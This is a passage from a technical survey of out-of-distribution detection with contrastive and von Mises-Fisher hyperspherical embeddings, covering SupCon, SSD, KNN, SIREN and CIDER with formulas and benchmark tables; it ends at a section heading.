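SupCon also classified slightly better than ordinary cross-entropy. With a ResNet-50, SupCon's accuracy was 96.0% on CIFAR-10 against 95.0% for cross-entropy, 76.5% against 75.3% on CIFAR-100, and 78.7% against 78.2% on ImageNet. Because SupCon processes two views of each image, Khosla and colleagues also trained the cross-entropy model on ImageNet with a doubled batch size and, separately, for much longer, but neither change closed the gap.

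### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, worked out what the label-free loss does to the arrangement of embeddings on the sphere. Writing f(x) for the unit-length embedding of x, they define two quantities, both better when lower:

L_align = E ‖f(x) − f(y)‖^α, over positive pairs (x, y)

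L_uniform = log E exp(−t ‖f(x) − f(y)‖²), over independent pairs (x, y)

Here E means the average, and α and t are positive constants, often both 2. Alignment measures how close the two views of an image lie. Uniformity measures how evenly the embeddings cover the sphere, and only the uniform distribution minimises it. Minimising the simpler average of all pairwise cosines would not ensure even coverage, because any distribution with its mean at the centre of the sphere minimises that average, including one with half of its points at each of two opposite poles.

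Their main theorem concerns the loss as the number of negatives M grows without limit. After subtracting log M, which doesn't depend on the network, the loss tends to

−(1/τ) E[ f(x) · f(y) ] + E_x [ log E_x' exp( f(x') · f(x) / τ ) ]

The first average is over positive pairs x and y, and the second is over independent x and x'. The alignment term on the left reaches its minimum exactly when both views of every image have the same embedding. If perfectly uniform encoders exist, they are exactly the encoders that minimise the uniformity term on the right.

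The theorem does not prove that training reaches both minima, and training on a finite dataset cannot, because perfect alignment reduces each image to a single point and finitely many points do not cover a sphere evenly. The two aims also compete in practice. When Wang and Isola further trained an encoder that had been trained with a poor temperature, improving only alignment or only uniformity lowered its classification accuracy, while improving both raised it.

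Uniformity can both help and hurt OOD detection. Wang and Isola point out that, on a finite dataset, the average inside the uniformity term's logarithm is proportional to a density estimate made by placing a vMF distribution with κ = 1/τ on every training embedding and averaging them. Minimizing this term therefore lowers the estimated density at the training images, whereas a density-based detector needs the density to be high at ID images and low elsewhere. If ID embeddings covered the whole sphere evenly, their density could not separate ID images from OOD images.

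In *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022) report results that fit this reasoning. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with MoCo, another label-free contrastive method, and scored images by a kernel density estimate, which likewise places a small distribution on every training embedding. The AUROC was about 57% on both CIFAR-100 and house numbers, not far above chance. A network trained with cross-entropy reached 88% and 95% using the same score. With SupCon's labels, by contrast, perfect alignment gathers a whole class at one point and leaves most of the sphere empty.

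### SSD and the Mahalanobis distance

Label-free training can still support good detection with a different score. In *SSD*, Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) train a network with SimCLR's loss, discard the projection head and normalise the encoder output, here called z. They compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the training embeddings, and give each test image the squared Mahalanobis distance

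s(x) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

A large value marks the image as OOD, so −s(x) is the OOD score. The formula takes the deviation of z from the mean along each principal direction of the training data, squares it and divides by the variance in that direction. A deviation of 0.1 adds 1 to the score where the variance is 0.01, but 100 where it is 0.0001. Euclidean distance does not divide by the variance, so the directions with the largest variance dominate it. Sehwag and colleagues found that these directions were the least useful for telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images.

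The score is based on the assumption that the embeddings follow a normal distribution, with log density −s(x)/2 plus a constant. The embeddings of ID images should then form an ellipsoidal cloud that thins out evenly from its centre. A normal distribution is more flexible than a vMF distribution because its spread can differ in every direction, but it extends off the unit sphere even though the embeddings all have unit length.

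Sehwag and colleagues also considered dividing the training data into clusters, each with its own mean and covariance, and measuring the distance to the nearest cluster. For features from the last part of the network, more clusters gave a lower AUROC, so they used a single cluster for all classes together. They did the same in SSD+, the variant that trains on labels with a supervised contrastive loss. The loss printed in their paper has the sum inside the logarithm, the version that did much worse on ImageNet. Later papers describe SSD+ as fitting one Gaussian per class, so results published under that name may come from somewhat different detectors.

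The table gives AUROC in percent. The supervised network uses cross-entropy and the same Mahalanobis score.

| ID data | OOD images | SSD, no labels | Supervised network | SSD+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 94.9 | 94.5 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.6 | 55.3 | 78.3 |

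SSD's ability to match a supervised network without using labels is impressive, but the last figure for SSD+ is misleading. The Mahalanobis distance gave only 72.1% on this pair. Sehwag and colleagues reached 78.3% by training a small classifier on the embeddings and using its softmax probabilities, compared with 78.0% for the ordinary softmax baseline. SSD also failed on ImageNet-O, a set of difficult natural images. With ImageNet as the ID data, its AUROC was 45.2%, compared with 75.5% for the supervised network.

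### KNN and the nearest training images

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the Gaussian assumption and proposed an alternative, KNN. They had tested the embeddings of each class for normality, and every class failed. This is weak evidence by itself, since a test on thousands of images can reject normality over departures too small to affect detection.

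1. Compute the encoder output of every training image, divide it by its length and store it.
2. Compute the normalised output z* of the test image in the same way.
3. Sort the stored embeddings by their Euclidean distance from z* and find the k-th nearest. Call its distance r_k.
4. Use −r_k as the OOD score.

KNN refers to this score on a network trained with cross-entropy, and KNN+ to the same score after SupCon training. The neighbor search does not use class labels.

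With k = 1, one odd training image could make inputs near it look in-distribution, while a very large k extends the search past the nearest class into others. Sun and colleagues chose k = 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

The distance r_k is also a density estimate in disguise. If k of n training embeddings lie within a distance r_k of z*, the density there is roughly

p(z*) ≈ k / (c · n · r_k^(m−1))

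where m is the length of the embedding vector and c a constant. A small r_k therefore means a high density. The formula also explains why subsampling works, because dividing k and n by the same number leaves the estimate about the same. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the training images, about ten per class, and reduced k from 1,000 to 10. The FPR95 of KNN+ rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%, while the time per image fell from 10.5 to 7.0 milliseconds, no more than the softmax baseline takes.

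Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding r_k is equivalent to thresholding an estimated probability of being ID, provided that OOD images are spread evenly wherever the ID density is low. The density estimate converges to the true density as the dataset grows, but its error bound includes the term (k/n)^(1/(m−1)). For CIFAR-10, with k = 50, n = 50,000 and m = 512, this term is 0.99, and only an impossibly large dataset would reduce it to 0.5, so the case for KNN depends on experiments. The estimate could be much better than the bound suggests if the embeddings occupy far fewer than 511 dimensions.

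### Why KNN needs normalisation

On ImageNet, dividing each embedding by its length lowered KNN+'s FPR95 by 61 points, to 38.5%. Without normalisation, it accepted nearly every OOD image as in-distribution.

Normalisation helps distance scores because ID images tended to have longer feature vectors than OOD images, and long vectors lie far apart even when the angle between them is moderate. Suppose a stored training embedding has length 10. An ID test image of length 10 at an angle of 60 degrees to it is 10.0 away. An OOD image of length 4 at 70 degrees is only 9.4 away, so it is scored as more familiar even though its direction differs more. After normalisation the distances are 1.00 for the ID image and 1.15 for the OOD image, so the ID image is correctly scored as closer.

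Sun and colleagues also found that the encoder output works better than the projection head's output on every OOD set, probably because the head's output is much smaller and retains less information. Ming and colleagues' later work also uses the encoder output at test time.

### The gain from training and the gain from the score

The table gives Sun and colleagues' averages in percent, over five OOD sets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

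| Detector | Training loss | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax baseline | Cross-entropy | 57.7 | 90.9 | 67.0 | 82.0 |
| Energy score | Cross-entropy | 38.0 | 93.1 | 58.4 | 86.2 |
| Mahalanobis | Cross-entropy | 37.9 | 86.5 | 87.4 | 55.5 |
| KNN | Cross-entropy | 29.2 | 94.6 | 54.7 | 84.4 |
| SSD+ | SupCon | 16.5 | 97.2 | 63.2 | 80.1 |
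| KNN+ | SupCon | 11.1 | 97.9 | 38.5 | 90.9 |

On CIFAR-10, KNN+ also did better than CSI, a contrastive detector whose score includes the feature norm. Most of the gain came from SupCon training, which lowered the FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour score by 18 points. On the SupCon network, replacing the Mahalanobis distance with nearest neighbours lowered FPR95 by 5 points.

On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour score without SupCon had a good average only because it did well on one dataset, texture images, where its FPR95 was 11%. On the other three datasets, one of plant and animal photographs and two of scenes, its FPR95 averaged 69%, compared with 67% for the softmax baseline and 60% for the energy score. Adding SupCon (KNN+) lowered the nearest-neighbour average on these three datasets to 46%.

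The networks in the CIFAR-10 comparison differ in training length as well as loss, because the SupCon network trained for 500 epochs (passes through the data) and the cross-entropy network for 100. Keshtmand and colleagues trained every network for 300 epochs. With the Mahalanobis distance, SupCon had a higher AUROC than cross-entropy on 14 of 16 dataset pairs, but with the kernel density estimate, which like KNN needs no labels and does not assume a Gaussian distribution, it did so on only five. Their results may disagree with those of Sun and colleagues partly because they scored a 128-number output instead of the larger encoder output that Sun and colleagues used.

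The advantage of nearest neighbours over the Mahalanobis distance is uncertain too. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, Ming and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 67.2% for SSD+ and 60.2% for KNN+. Zou, Wan and colleagues report 62.3% and 62.2% in *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using the same type of network and the same five OOD sets. Near-OOD images remained difficult under either score. When Sun and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 images, SSD+ wrongly accepted 45.5% of them as in-distribution and KNN+ 38.8%.

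### Good for classification, good for detection?

SSD+ and KNN+ both applied a loss designed for classification to detection without changing it. Their success encouraged the belief that embeddings good for classification are also good for detection. Sehwag and colleagues had direct evidence for this. When they raised the temperature of the label-free loss from 0.001 to 0.5 in three steps, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose at every step, from 70.8% to 90.5%, as did AUROC on CIFAR-100, from 66.7% to 89.5%.

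Such a comparison includes both poor and good networks, and the relationship between accuracy and detection seems to disappear among the good ones. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their ImageNet training. More accurate networks tended to detect better up to the standard network's accuracy of 76%, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level the correlation was −0.08, too weak to call a decline. For KNN, detection improved only modestly even below 76%.

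Ming and colleagues identified a more specific weakness in SupCon. It separates classes enough to classify them, but detection benefits from more separation. The loss pushes classes apart because negatives appear in its denominator, but each negative pushes in proportion to its share of that sum. In the worked batch, the truck views lie 78 and 84 degrees from the cat and could move much farther away, but their shares are only 0.09% and 0.03%, so they have almost no effect on the next training step.

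The same holds for a full set of classes. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, each gathered at a single point, with every pair 75 degrees apart, about the average that Ming and colleagues measured for SupCon on CIFAR-10. At τ = 0.1, the nine other classes together make up about 0.5% of the sum in the loss's denominator, so moving them farther apart could lower the loss by only about 0.005. The extra distance wouldn't improve classification, but an unfamiliar image may well land between two classes, and a wider gap would leave it farther from both.

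Ming and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100 show that embeddings with similar ID accuracy can differ in how well they support OOD detection. Their compactness loss alone gave an ID accuracy of 75.2%, compared with 75.1% for SupCon. Adding a term that spreads the prototypes apart barely changed accuracy (75.4%) but raised the average AUROC from 85.7% to 87.7%.

Zou and colleagues later stated the argument as a theorem, in which the false positive rate of a distance-based score is proportional to the average distance within classes divided by the average distance between classes. Both averages are computed from ID images alone, so the result cannot hold for every kind of OOD image. The dogs that Li and colleagues' network placed among the cats are one exception.

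## The first von Mises-Fisher training losses, 2021–2022

A cosine classifier can be read as a vMF model in which all classes share the same concentration κ. *von Mises–Fisher Loss* (Scott, Gallagher and Mozer, 2021) instead gave each image its own κ to represent how certain the image's direction is, while in *SIREN* (Du, Gozum and colleagues, 2022) κ varies by class and describes how tightly the class clusters around its prototype. All three approaches are called vMF training, but their formulas differ.

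| κ belongs to | Probability of class c | What training can adjust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all classes together | exp(κ μ_c · z) / Σ_j exp(κ μ_j · z) | directions only, if κ is fixed |
| each class | Z_d(κ_c) exp(κ_c μ_c · z) / Σ_j Z_d(κ_j) exp(κ_j μ_j · z) | also the spread of each class |
| each image | average of exp(s μ_c · z) / Σ_j exp(s μ_j · z) over random directions z drawn around the image's own direction | also the certainty of each image |

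Only Du and colleagues tested OOD detection, using the output of object detectors rather than whole images. Scott and colleagues studied how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy.

### Feature norms and classification errors

Scott and colleagues started from the observation that, in ordinary cosine classifiers, handwritten digits with short embeddings were noisy or oddly drawn while those with long embeddings were clear, even though the cosine loss ignores the feature norm ‖h‖. They then measured how well ‖h‖ separates correctly classified test images from misclassified ones. The table gives the AUROC in percent. All the images are ID, so the figures measure error prediction, not OOD detection.

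| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary softmax | 92 | 84 | 84 | 66 |
| Hyperbolic | 91 | 81 | 87 | 70 |
| Cosine | 93 | 84 | 90 | 84 |
| ArcFace | 95 | 89 | 90 | 80 |
| vMF | 97 | 88 | 82 | 80 |

Fashion-MNIST contains small grey pictures of clothing. The hyperbolic loss places embeddings inside a ball with a curved geometry. The cosine row is surprising because, on CIFAR-100, the norm predicted errors far better in the network trained with the cosine loss, which discards the norm, than in the ordinary softmax network, which uses it to set its confidence.

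Scott and colleagues suggest that this happens because an ambiguous image resembles training images with several labels, and each label pulls the image's embedding in a different direction. If the pulls roughly cancel, the embedding ends up near the origin. They designed the vMF loss to use the information in the embedding's norm, but the last row shows mixed success. On both CIFAR datasets, the norm predicted errors less well under the vMF loss than under the cosine loss.

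### A loss that averages over directions

The vMF loss treats the network's output h as a description of a distribution instead of a point. The direction of h is the mean direction, and its length is the concentration:

z ~ vMF( h/‖h‖, κ = ‖h‖ )

The longer the embedding, the closer its draws z lie to its own direction. Scott and colleagues treat the class weights the same way. The learned weight vector w_j of class j gives a random unit vector u_j with mean direction w_j/‖w_j‖ and concentration ‖w_j‖. The loss for an image of class y is the average cross-entropy over all these draws, where s is the scale of the cosines:

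L = E[ −log ( exp(s u_y · z) / Σ_j exp(s u_j · z) ) ]

The effect on confidence is easiest to see at test time, when the classifier averages the softmax probabilities over an image's draws. If half the draws give the leading class a probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.45, the classifier outputs 0.70. A clearer image with the same mean direction but a longer embedding has draws that stay near 0.95. An ordinary cosine classifier would give both images the same probability.

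Training needs a version of the loss that a computer can evaluate quickly. Writing out the logarithm splits it into two parts:

L = E[ log Σ_j exp(s u_j · z) ] − s A_d(‖w_y‖) A_d(‖h‖) cos θ_y

Here θ_y is the angle between h and w_y, and A_d(κ) = I_(d/2)(κ)/I_(d/2−1)(κ) is the ratio of Bessel functions that gives the average cosine between draws and their mean direction. The second part is exact because z and u_y are independent. It rewards a longer embedding if the embedding points towards its class, and penalises a longer one if it points more than 90 degrees away.

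The first part has no closed form, so Scott and colleagues replace it with an upper bound. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. They can therefore move the average over the class weights inside the logarithm, where it becomes solvable. Multiplying the vMF density of u_j by exp(s u_j · z) gives another exponential of the same kind, with w_j + s z in place of w_j, so its integral is known:

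E[ exp(s u_j · z) ] = Z_d(‖w_j‖) / Z_d(‖w_j + s z‖)

Training then minimises

E_z[ log Σ_j Z_d(‖w_j‖) / Z_d(‖w_j + s z‖) ] − s A_d(‖w_y‖) A_d(‖h‖) cos θ_y

Scott and colleagues estimate the only remaining average, the one over z, by drawing random directions. They found ten draws per image sufficient in both training and testing. At test time they also draw the class weights at random.

### Bessel functions and initialisation

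The loss and its gradients need A_d and Z_d at every training step, and the existing code for sampling from a vMF distribution computed Bessel functions slowly, outside the graphics processor. Scott and colleagues avoid computing them at all. For A_d they take the midpoint of two known bounds:

κ / ( (d−1)/2 + √( ((d+1)/2)² + κ² ) ) ≤ A_d(κ) ≤ κ / ( (d−1)/2 + √( ((d−1)/2)² + κ² ) )

In 128 dimensions with κ = 60.5, the bounds on A_d(κ) are 0.398 and 0.400, so the approximation error is small. The derivative of log Z_d(κ) is −A_d(κ), so integrating the approximation also approximates log Z_d(κ), up to an unknown constant. This constant cancels in the loss, which contains only ratios of normalisers.

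The network failed to train when Scott and colleagues initialised the class weights in the standard ways, especially in high dimensions, because the weight vectors were too short. In 128 dimensions, samples from the von Mises-Fisher distribution defined by a vector of length 1 have an average cosine of only 0.008 with the mean direction. The samples are therefore spread almost uniformly over the sphere, and the vector's direction barely affects the loss. Scott and colleagues traced the failure to the resulting near-zero gradients.

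Their remedy is to choose a starting value λ for the average cosine and solve the upper bound for κ:

κ = λ (d − 1) / (1 − λ²)

With λ = 0.4, the value they used for classification, this gives the κ of 60.5 in 128 dimensions. They draw the initial class weights from a normal distribution that produces roughly this length. For the embeddings, they pass the training data through the untrained network once, measure the outputs and multiply all later outputs by a suitable constant. With these measures, the loss adds little training time. On CIFAR-100, an epoch took 35 seconds, compared with 28 for the cosine loss, and training needed about 1.1 times as many epochs.

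### Calibration before and after temperature scaling

A classifier is well calibrated if it is right on about 80% of the images to which it assigns 80% confidence. Scott and colleagues sorted test images by confidence into 15 groups of equal size and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. The table gives this average, called the expected calibration error, in percent, so lower is better. The second figure in each cell is the error after temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant chosen on held-out ID images.

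| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary softmax | 2.4 / 0.4 | 12.4 / 5.5 | 8.8 / 2.7 | 20.6 / 2.2 |
| Hyperbolic | 2.8 / 1.4 | 13.2 / 7.2 | 8.9 / 2.8 | 22.0 / 2.6 |
| Cosine | 1.8 / 1.6 | 7.9 / 4.2 | 8.9 / 6.4 | 21.8 / 10.8 |
| ArcFace | 2.3 / 1.7 | 11.0 / 7.2 | 10.0 / 8.7 | 26.4 / 15.7 |
| vMF | 1.6 / 1.5 | 4.2 / 5.0 | 5.9 / 5.3 | 7.9 / 8.0 |

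Before temperature scaling, the vMF loss had the lowest calibration error on every dataset, with accuracy close to that of the other losses. On CIFAR-100 its calibration error was less than 40% of the next lowest. Scaling hardly changed the vMF loss's error but reduced that of ordinary softmax so much that softmax did better on three of the four datasets. The vMF loss therefore helps most when there are no images to spare for tuning. Scott and colleagues suspect that scaling works less well on the spherical losses because these already learn a temperature during training, and they leave open how best to calibrate models trained with these losses.

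Scott and colleagues also tested retrieval, in which a system finds other photographs of the same class among classes absent from training. The vMF loss did well on car models but was the worst of the five losses on Stanford Online Products, which had 9,620 training classes. They think the Jensen bound becomes loose when there are many classes, but they did not measure the gap. Their explanation is not obviously right, because a sum of many independent terms usually varies less relative to its size, which would tighten the bound.

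Calibration and retrieval results don't show whether the loss helps with OOD images. Calibration compares confidence with accuracy on images from the trained classes. Retrieval involves new classes, but it measures how well the network groups them, not whether it can tell them from the trained ones. In a test on photographs of cars, the images with the smallest κ showed cars that were far away or at awkward angles, so these were uncertain images of familiar objects. A sharp photograph of an unknown object might also get a small κ, but the loss does nothing to ensure it. *A Non-isotropic Probabilistic Take on Proxy-based Deep Metric Learning* (2022) likewise models each image as a vMF distribution to represent the image's uncertainty, and lets the spread of a class differ between directions.

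### What a separate κ for each class changes

Scott and colleagues criticise earlier vMF losses, including that of Hasnat and colleagues, for giving all classes one fixed κ, which is convenient but makes the model less flexible. When concentrations differ, the log odds between two equally common classes a and b are

κ_a μ_a · z − κ_b μ_b · z + log Z_d(κ_a) − log Z_d(κ_b)

The last two terms, the normalisers, no longer cancel, and leaving them out would distort the classification. Take a loose class with κ = 10 and a tight class with κ = 20 in 16 dimensions, where Z_d(10) is about 410 times Z_d(20). For an embedding with a cosine of 0.3 to both prototypes, the first two terms alone favour the tight class by 20 to 1 because its κ is larger. Including the normalisers reverses this to about 20 to 1 in favour of the loose class, which is more sensible because members of a loose class often lie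 far from their prototype. At a cosine of 0.9 to both, the full formula favours the tight class by about 20 to 1.

Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2024), in *DINO as a von Mises-Fisher mixture model*, found that DINO, a widely used method for training image networks without labels, leaves out the von Mises-Fisher normaliser. DINO compares images with learned prototypes. When the prototypes can have any length, that length acts as the concentration κ, and without the normaliser the network can raise a prototype's logits just by lengthening it. With the normaliser, lengthening a prototype helps only if the images assigned to it also lie close to it. Adding the normaliser raised nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet from 70.5% to 70.9%, compared with 69.9% when all prototypes had length one and so shared one κ. It also made training stable for a larger network that had otherwise required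 prototypes of length one.

The gradient shows what a learned κ_c responds to. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Calibrated Hyper-Sphere Representation via Distribution Overlap Coefficient for Long-tailed Learning*, derive it for an image of class c:

∂ log P(c | z) / ∂κ_c = (1 − P(c | z)) · (μ_c · z − A_d(κ_c))

Training raises κ_c if the image lies closer to its prototype than the current κ_c implies on average, and lowers it if the image lies farther away. Setting the average of the second factor to zero would give the maximum-likelihood estimate of κ. But the first factor gives almost no weight to images the network already classifies with confidence, and images of other classes change κ_c in the opposite direction. The learned κ_c therefore depends both on the spread of a class and on how hard the class is to tell from its neighbours. Wang, Fu and colleagues trained a classifier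 on unbalanced data and found that the classes with the most images had larger κ. They studied classification and segmentation, not OOD detection.

### SIREN: loss, prototypes and scores

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds in a picture and assigns the object to one of the classes it was trained on. An OOD detector should flag boxes around objects of unknown classes, such as an animal on the road that a driving system has labelled as a pedestrian. To do this, Du and colleagues add a small branch to an existing object detector.

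1. A two-layer projection head reduces the 256 features of each object to d numbers, which SIREN normalises to a unit vector z. The dimension d is 16 or 64, depending on the dataset.
2. The loss −log P(y | z), with a separate κ_c for each class, joins the detector's usual losses with a weight of 1.5. Every κ_c starts at 10, and gradient descent adjusts it.
3. Each new embedding z of class c moves the prototype slightly: μ_c becomes 0.95 μ_c + 0.05 z, rescaled to length one.

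The third step avoids repeatedly recomputing the average of all training objects. An old prototype's weight halves in about 14 updates, so the prototypes follow the embeddings as the network changes.

Du and colleagues compare two OOD scores. The first is the highest vMF density that any class assigns to the object:

S_vMF = max_c Z_d(κ_c) exp(κ_c μ_c · z)

The second is the nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues, with k = 10. Both use the output of the projection head, although Sun and colleagues preferred the encoder output.

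If all classes shared one κ, the density score would rank objects exactly as the largest cosine does, but separate concentrations change the ranking. In the 16-dimensional example, the density at the prototype is about 50 times higher for the tight class than for the loose one. A single threshold for all classes is therefore likely to flag more ID objects from loose classes than from tight ones. The nearest-neighbour score has a similar bias because training embeddings lie farther apart in a loose class.

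### Results on unknown objects

Du and colleagues trained detectors on PASCAL-VOC (everyday photographs with 20 labelled classes) and BDD100K (driving scenes with ten). The OOD pictures came from MS-COCO and OpenImages. The main experiments use Deformable-DETR, a transformer-based detector. Each cell gives the MS-COCO result, then the OpenImages result, in percent.

| Detector | PASCAL-VOC, AUROC | PASCAL-VOC, FPR95 | BDD100K, AUROC | BDD100K, FPR95 |
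| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis | 50.3 / 49.1 | 97.4 / 97.9 | 76.8 / 78.0 | 70.9 / 71.4 |
| KNN, without the vMF loss | 62.2 / 59.6 | 91.8 / 91.4 | 80.9 / 79.6 | 64.8 / 61.1 |
| OW-DETR | 55.7 / 57.8 | 93.1 / 93.8 | 70.3 / 73.8 | 80.8 / 77.4 |
| Dismax | 75.2 / 70.7 | 82.1 / 76.4 | 72.1 / 67.2 | 77.6 / 81.2 |
| SIREN, vMF density | 76.1 / 71.1 | 75.5 / 78.4 | 80.1 / 79.8 | 67.5 / 66.3 |
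| SIREN, nearest neighbour | 78.2 / 74.9 | 64.8 / 66.0 | 86.6 / 89.0 | 54.0 / 47.3 |

Du and colleagues emphasise SIREN's gain of 22.5 AUROC points over OW-DETR, which learns about unknown objects from confident detections that match no label. Dismax, which trains with class prototypes as SIREN does, came much closer on PASCAL-VOC, where SIREN's best version scored 3 to 4 points higher. SIREN did not reduce the detector's accuracy on known objects.

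The training helped more than the density score. With nearest-neighbour scoring, adding the vMF loss raised AUROC by 15 to 16 points on PASCAL-VOC and by 6 to 9 points on BDD100K. The vMF density, the score that matches the training loss, was worse than nearest neighbours in all four comparisons. On BDD100K, it did no better overall than nearest neighbours did on a detector trained without the vMF loss. This suggests that the embeddings within a class do not follow a vMF distribution, even after training that assumes one.

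Learning a separate κ for each class did only slightly better than the best shared, fixed κ in the one comparison that Du and colleagues report, which used PASCAL-VOC against MS-COCO and the nearest-neighbour score. The AUROC was 78.2% with learned values and 77.7% with κ = 10 for all classes. Other fixed values gave between 74.9% (κ = 1) and 77.3% (κ = 5). The comparison doesn't separate the effect of learning κ from the effect of giving each class its own, so a single learned κ might have done just as well.

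Learned concentrations mattered more for the density score. Replacing them at test time with values estimated from the finished embeddings lowered the AUROC from 76.1% to 73.0% on MS-COCO and from 71.1% to 70.3% on OpenImages. Du and colleagues attribute the drop to imprecise estimates. But the standard approximation is usually close, so another possible reason is that a κ learned through the loss captures how a class differs from its neighbours, as the gradient above implies.

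The test counts every detection in its OOD pictures as OOD, even though some of these pictures contain objects from the trained classes. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) inspected the OOD pictures used with PASCAL-VOC and found people or parts of people in 106 and dining tables in 142. The test therefore penalises a detector for correctly recognising a person. It also ignores objects that the detector misses. A standard detector trained on BDD100K found nothing in 59% of the OpenImages pictures. AUROC and FPR95 therefore measure how well a score sorts the boxes a detector has drawn, not how many unknown objects it notices. Montoya and colleagues did not retest SIREN on their corrected benchmark.

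### From objects to whole images

SIREN's loss, its moving prototypes and both of its scores need only one embedding and one label per item, so they apply unchanged to a whole-image classifier. Such a classifier also avoids missed objects, because it scores every image. Wang, Fu and colleagues had already trained whole-image classifiers with a separate κ per class. *MARVEL* (2026) notes that most later vMF classifiers still give each class only one mean direction.

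The size of the improvement is less likely to carry over to whole-image classifiers. Du and colleagues show that the ordinary Deformable-DETR produces irregular embeddings, and the Mahalanobis score on them was no better than chance on PASCAL-VOC. Sehwag and colleagues' results with the same score show that whole-image classifiers have a better baseline. Du and colleagues' second experiment, on the older detector Faster R-CNN, may be a better guide because that network classifies objects with an ordinary softmax. The AUROCs below are for PASCAL-VOC, again with MS-COCO first and OpenImages second.

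| Detector on Faster R-CNN | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy score | 83.7 / 83.0 | 56.9 / 58.7 |
| KNN, without the vMF loss | 87.1 / 84.5 | 52.7 / 53.7 |
| VOS | 88.7 / 85.2 | 47.5 / 51.3 |
| SIREN, vMF density | 85.4 / 82.8 | 64.7 / 68.5 |
| SIREN, nearest neighbour | 89.7 / 88.8 | 47.5 / 50.4 |

Here the vMF loss raised the nearest-neighbour AUROC by only 2.5 and 4.3 points. SIREN with nearest neighbours was slightly better than VOS, which trains on artificial outliers, and took about half as long to train (2.1 hours versus 4.3). The density score again did worse, with a higher FPR95 than the energy score on a detector trained without the vMF loss.

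## CIDER and the separation of class prototypes, 2022–2023

SupCon almost stops pushing two classes apart once the network can distinguish them. SIREN's vMF loss has the same weakness, because it too rewards only correct classification. *CIDER* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022), short for compactness and dispersion regularized learning, therefore added a second loss that drives the class prototypes apart. The final version of the paper, *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, appeared in 2023. It uses the same two losses but a different OOD score, and several results changed.

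### One training step

Each step starts from a batch of 512 images, with two randomly altered views of each, as in SupCon.

1. The encoder, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 or a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-100, turns each view into a feature vector.
2. A projection head reduces this vector to 128 numbers, and normalisation gives a unit vector z. The head is a single linear layer for CIFAR-10 and a two-layer nonlinear network for CIFAR-100.
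3. Each z of class c moves the prototype of its class as in SIREN: μ_c becomes α μ_c + (1 − α) z, rescaled to length one, with α = 0.95 by default.
4. The compactness loss compares every z with all C prototypes, and the dispersion loss compares the prototypes with one another.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and the head to lower a weighted sum of the two losses.

The compactness loss for a view of class y, L_comp, is −log P(y | z), the cross-entropy on scaled cosines from the earlier sections.

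The dispersion loss contains no individual images, only prototypes:

L_dis = (1/C) Σ_i log [ (1/(C−1)) Σ_(j≠i) exp(μ_i · μ_j / τ) ]

The total loss is L_dis + λ_c L_comp, with τ = 0.1 and λ_c = 2. Ming and colleagues chose λ_c to give the two terms similar values at the start of training. Their printed formula sums the compactness loss over the batch, but training presumably uses the average. With a hundred classes, an image equally close to every prototype has a compactness loss of log 100, or 4.6. A sum over 512 such images would exceed 2,000, while the dispersion loss cannot exceed 10.

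After training, a linear classifier on the frozen encoder predicts the class, as with SupCon. To detect OOD images, the final version applies the KNN+ nearest-neighbour score to the normalised encoder output. The first version used the Mahalanobis distance.

### The likelihood of the label

In the final version, Ming and colleagues derive the compactness loss from a vMF model with one κ for all classes, and describe the training as maximum likelihood estimation. Training maximises the product of P(y | z) over the training images, which is the likelihood of the labels given the embeddings. Fitting a vMF distribution to the embeddings would instead mean maximising the product of the densities p(z; μ_y, κ). The two can differ greatly. Inputs A and B, discussed earlier, had equal posteriors, but their densities differed by a factor of 403.

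If the network were trained on the density alone, gradient descent could give every training image the highest possible density by moving the embeddings and prototypes of all classes to a single point. The density would be as high as with ten well-separated classes, but the network could no longer classify anything. Training on the posterior prevents this, because raising the posterior requires an image to be closer to its own prototype than to the others.

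CIDER does not use the vMF density at test time either. Neither the nearest-neighbour distance nor the Mahalanobis distance depends on κ, and the first version of the paper introduced the same two losses without mentioning a vMF distribution. In CIDER, the distribution is therefore an interpretation of the compactness loss, and good detection results do not show that the embeddings of a class follow a vMF distribution.

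### Why the dispersion loss keeps pushing

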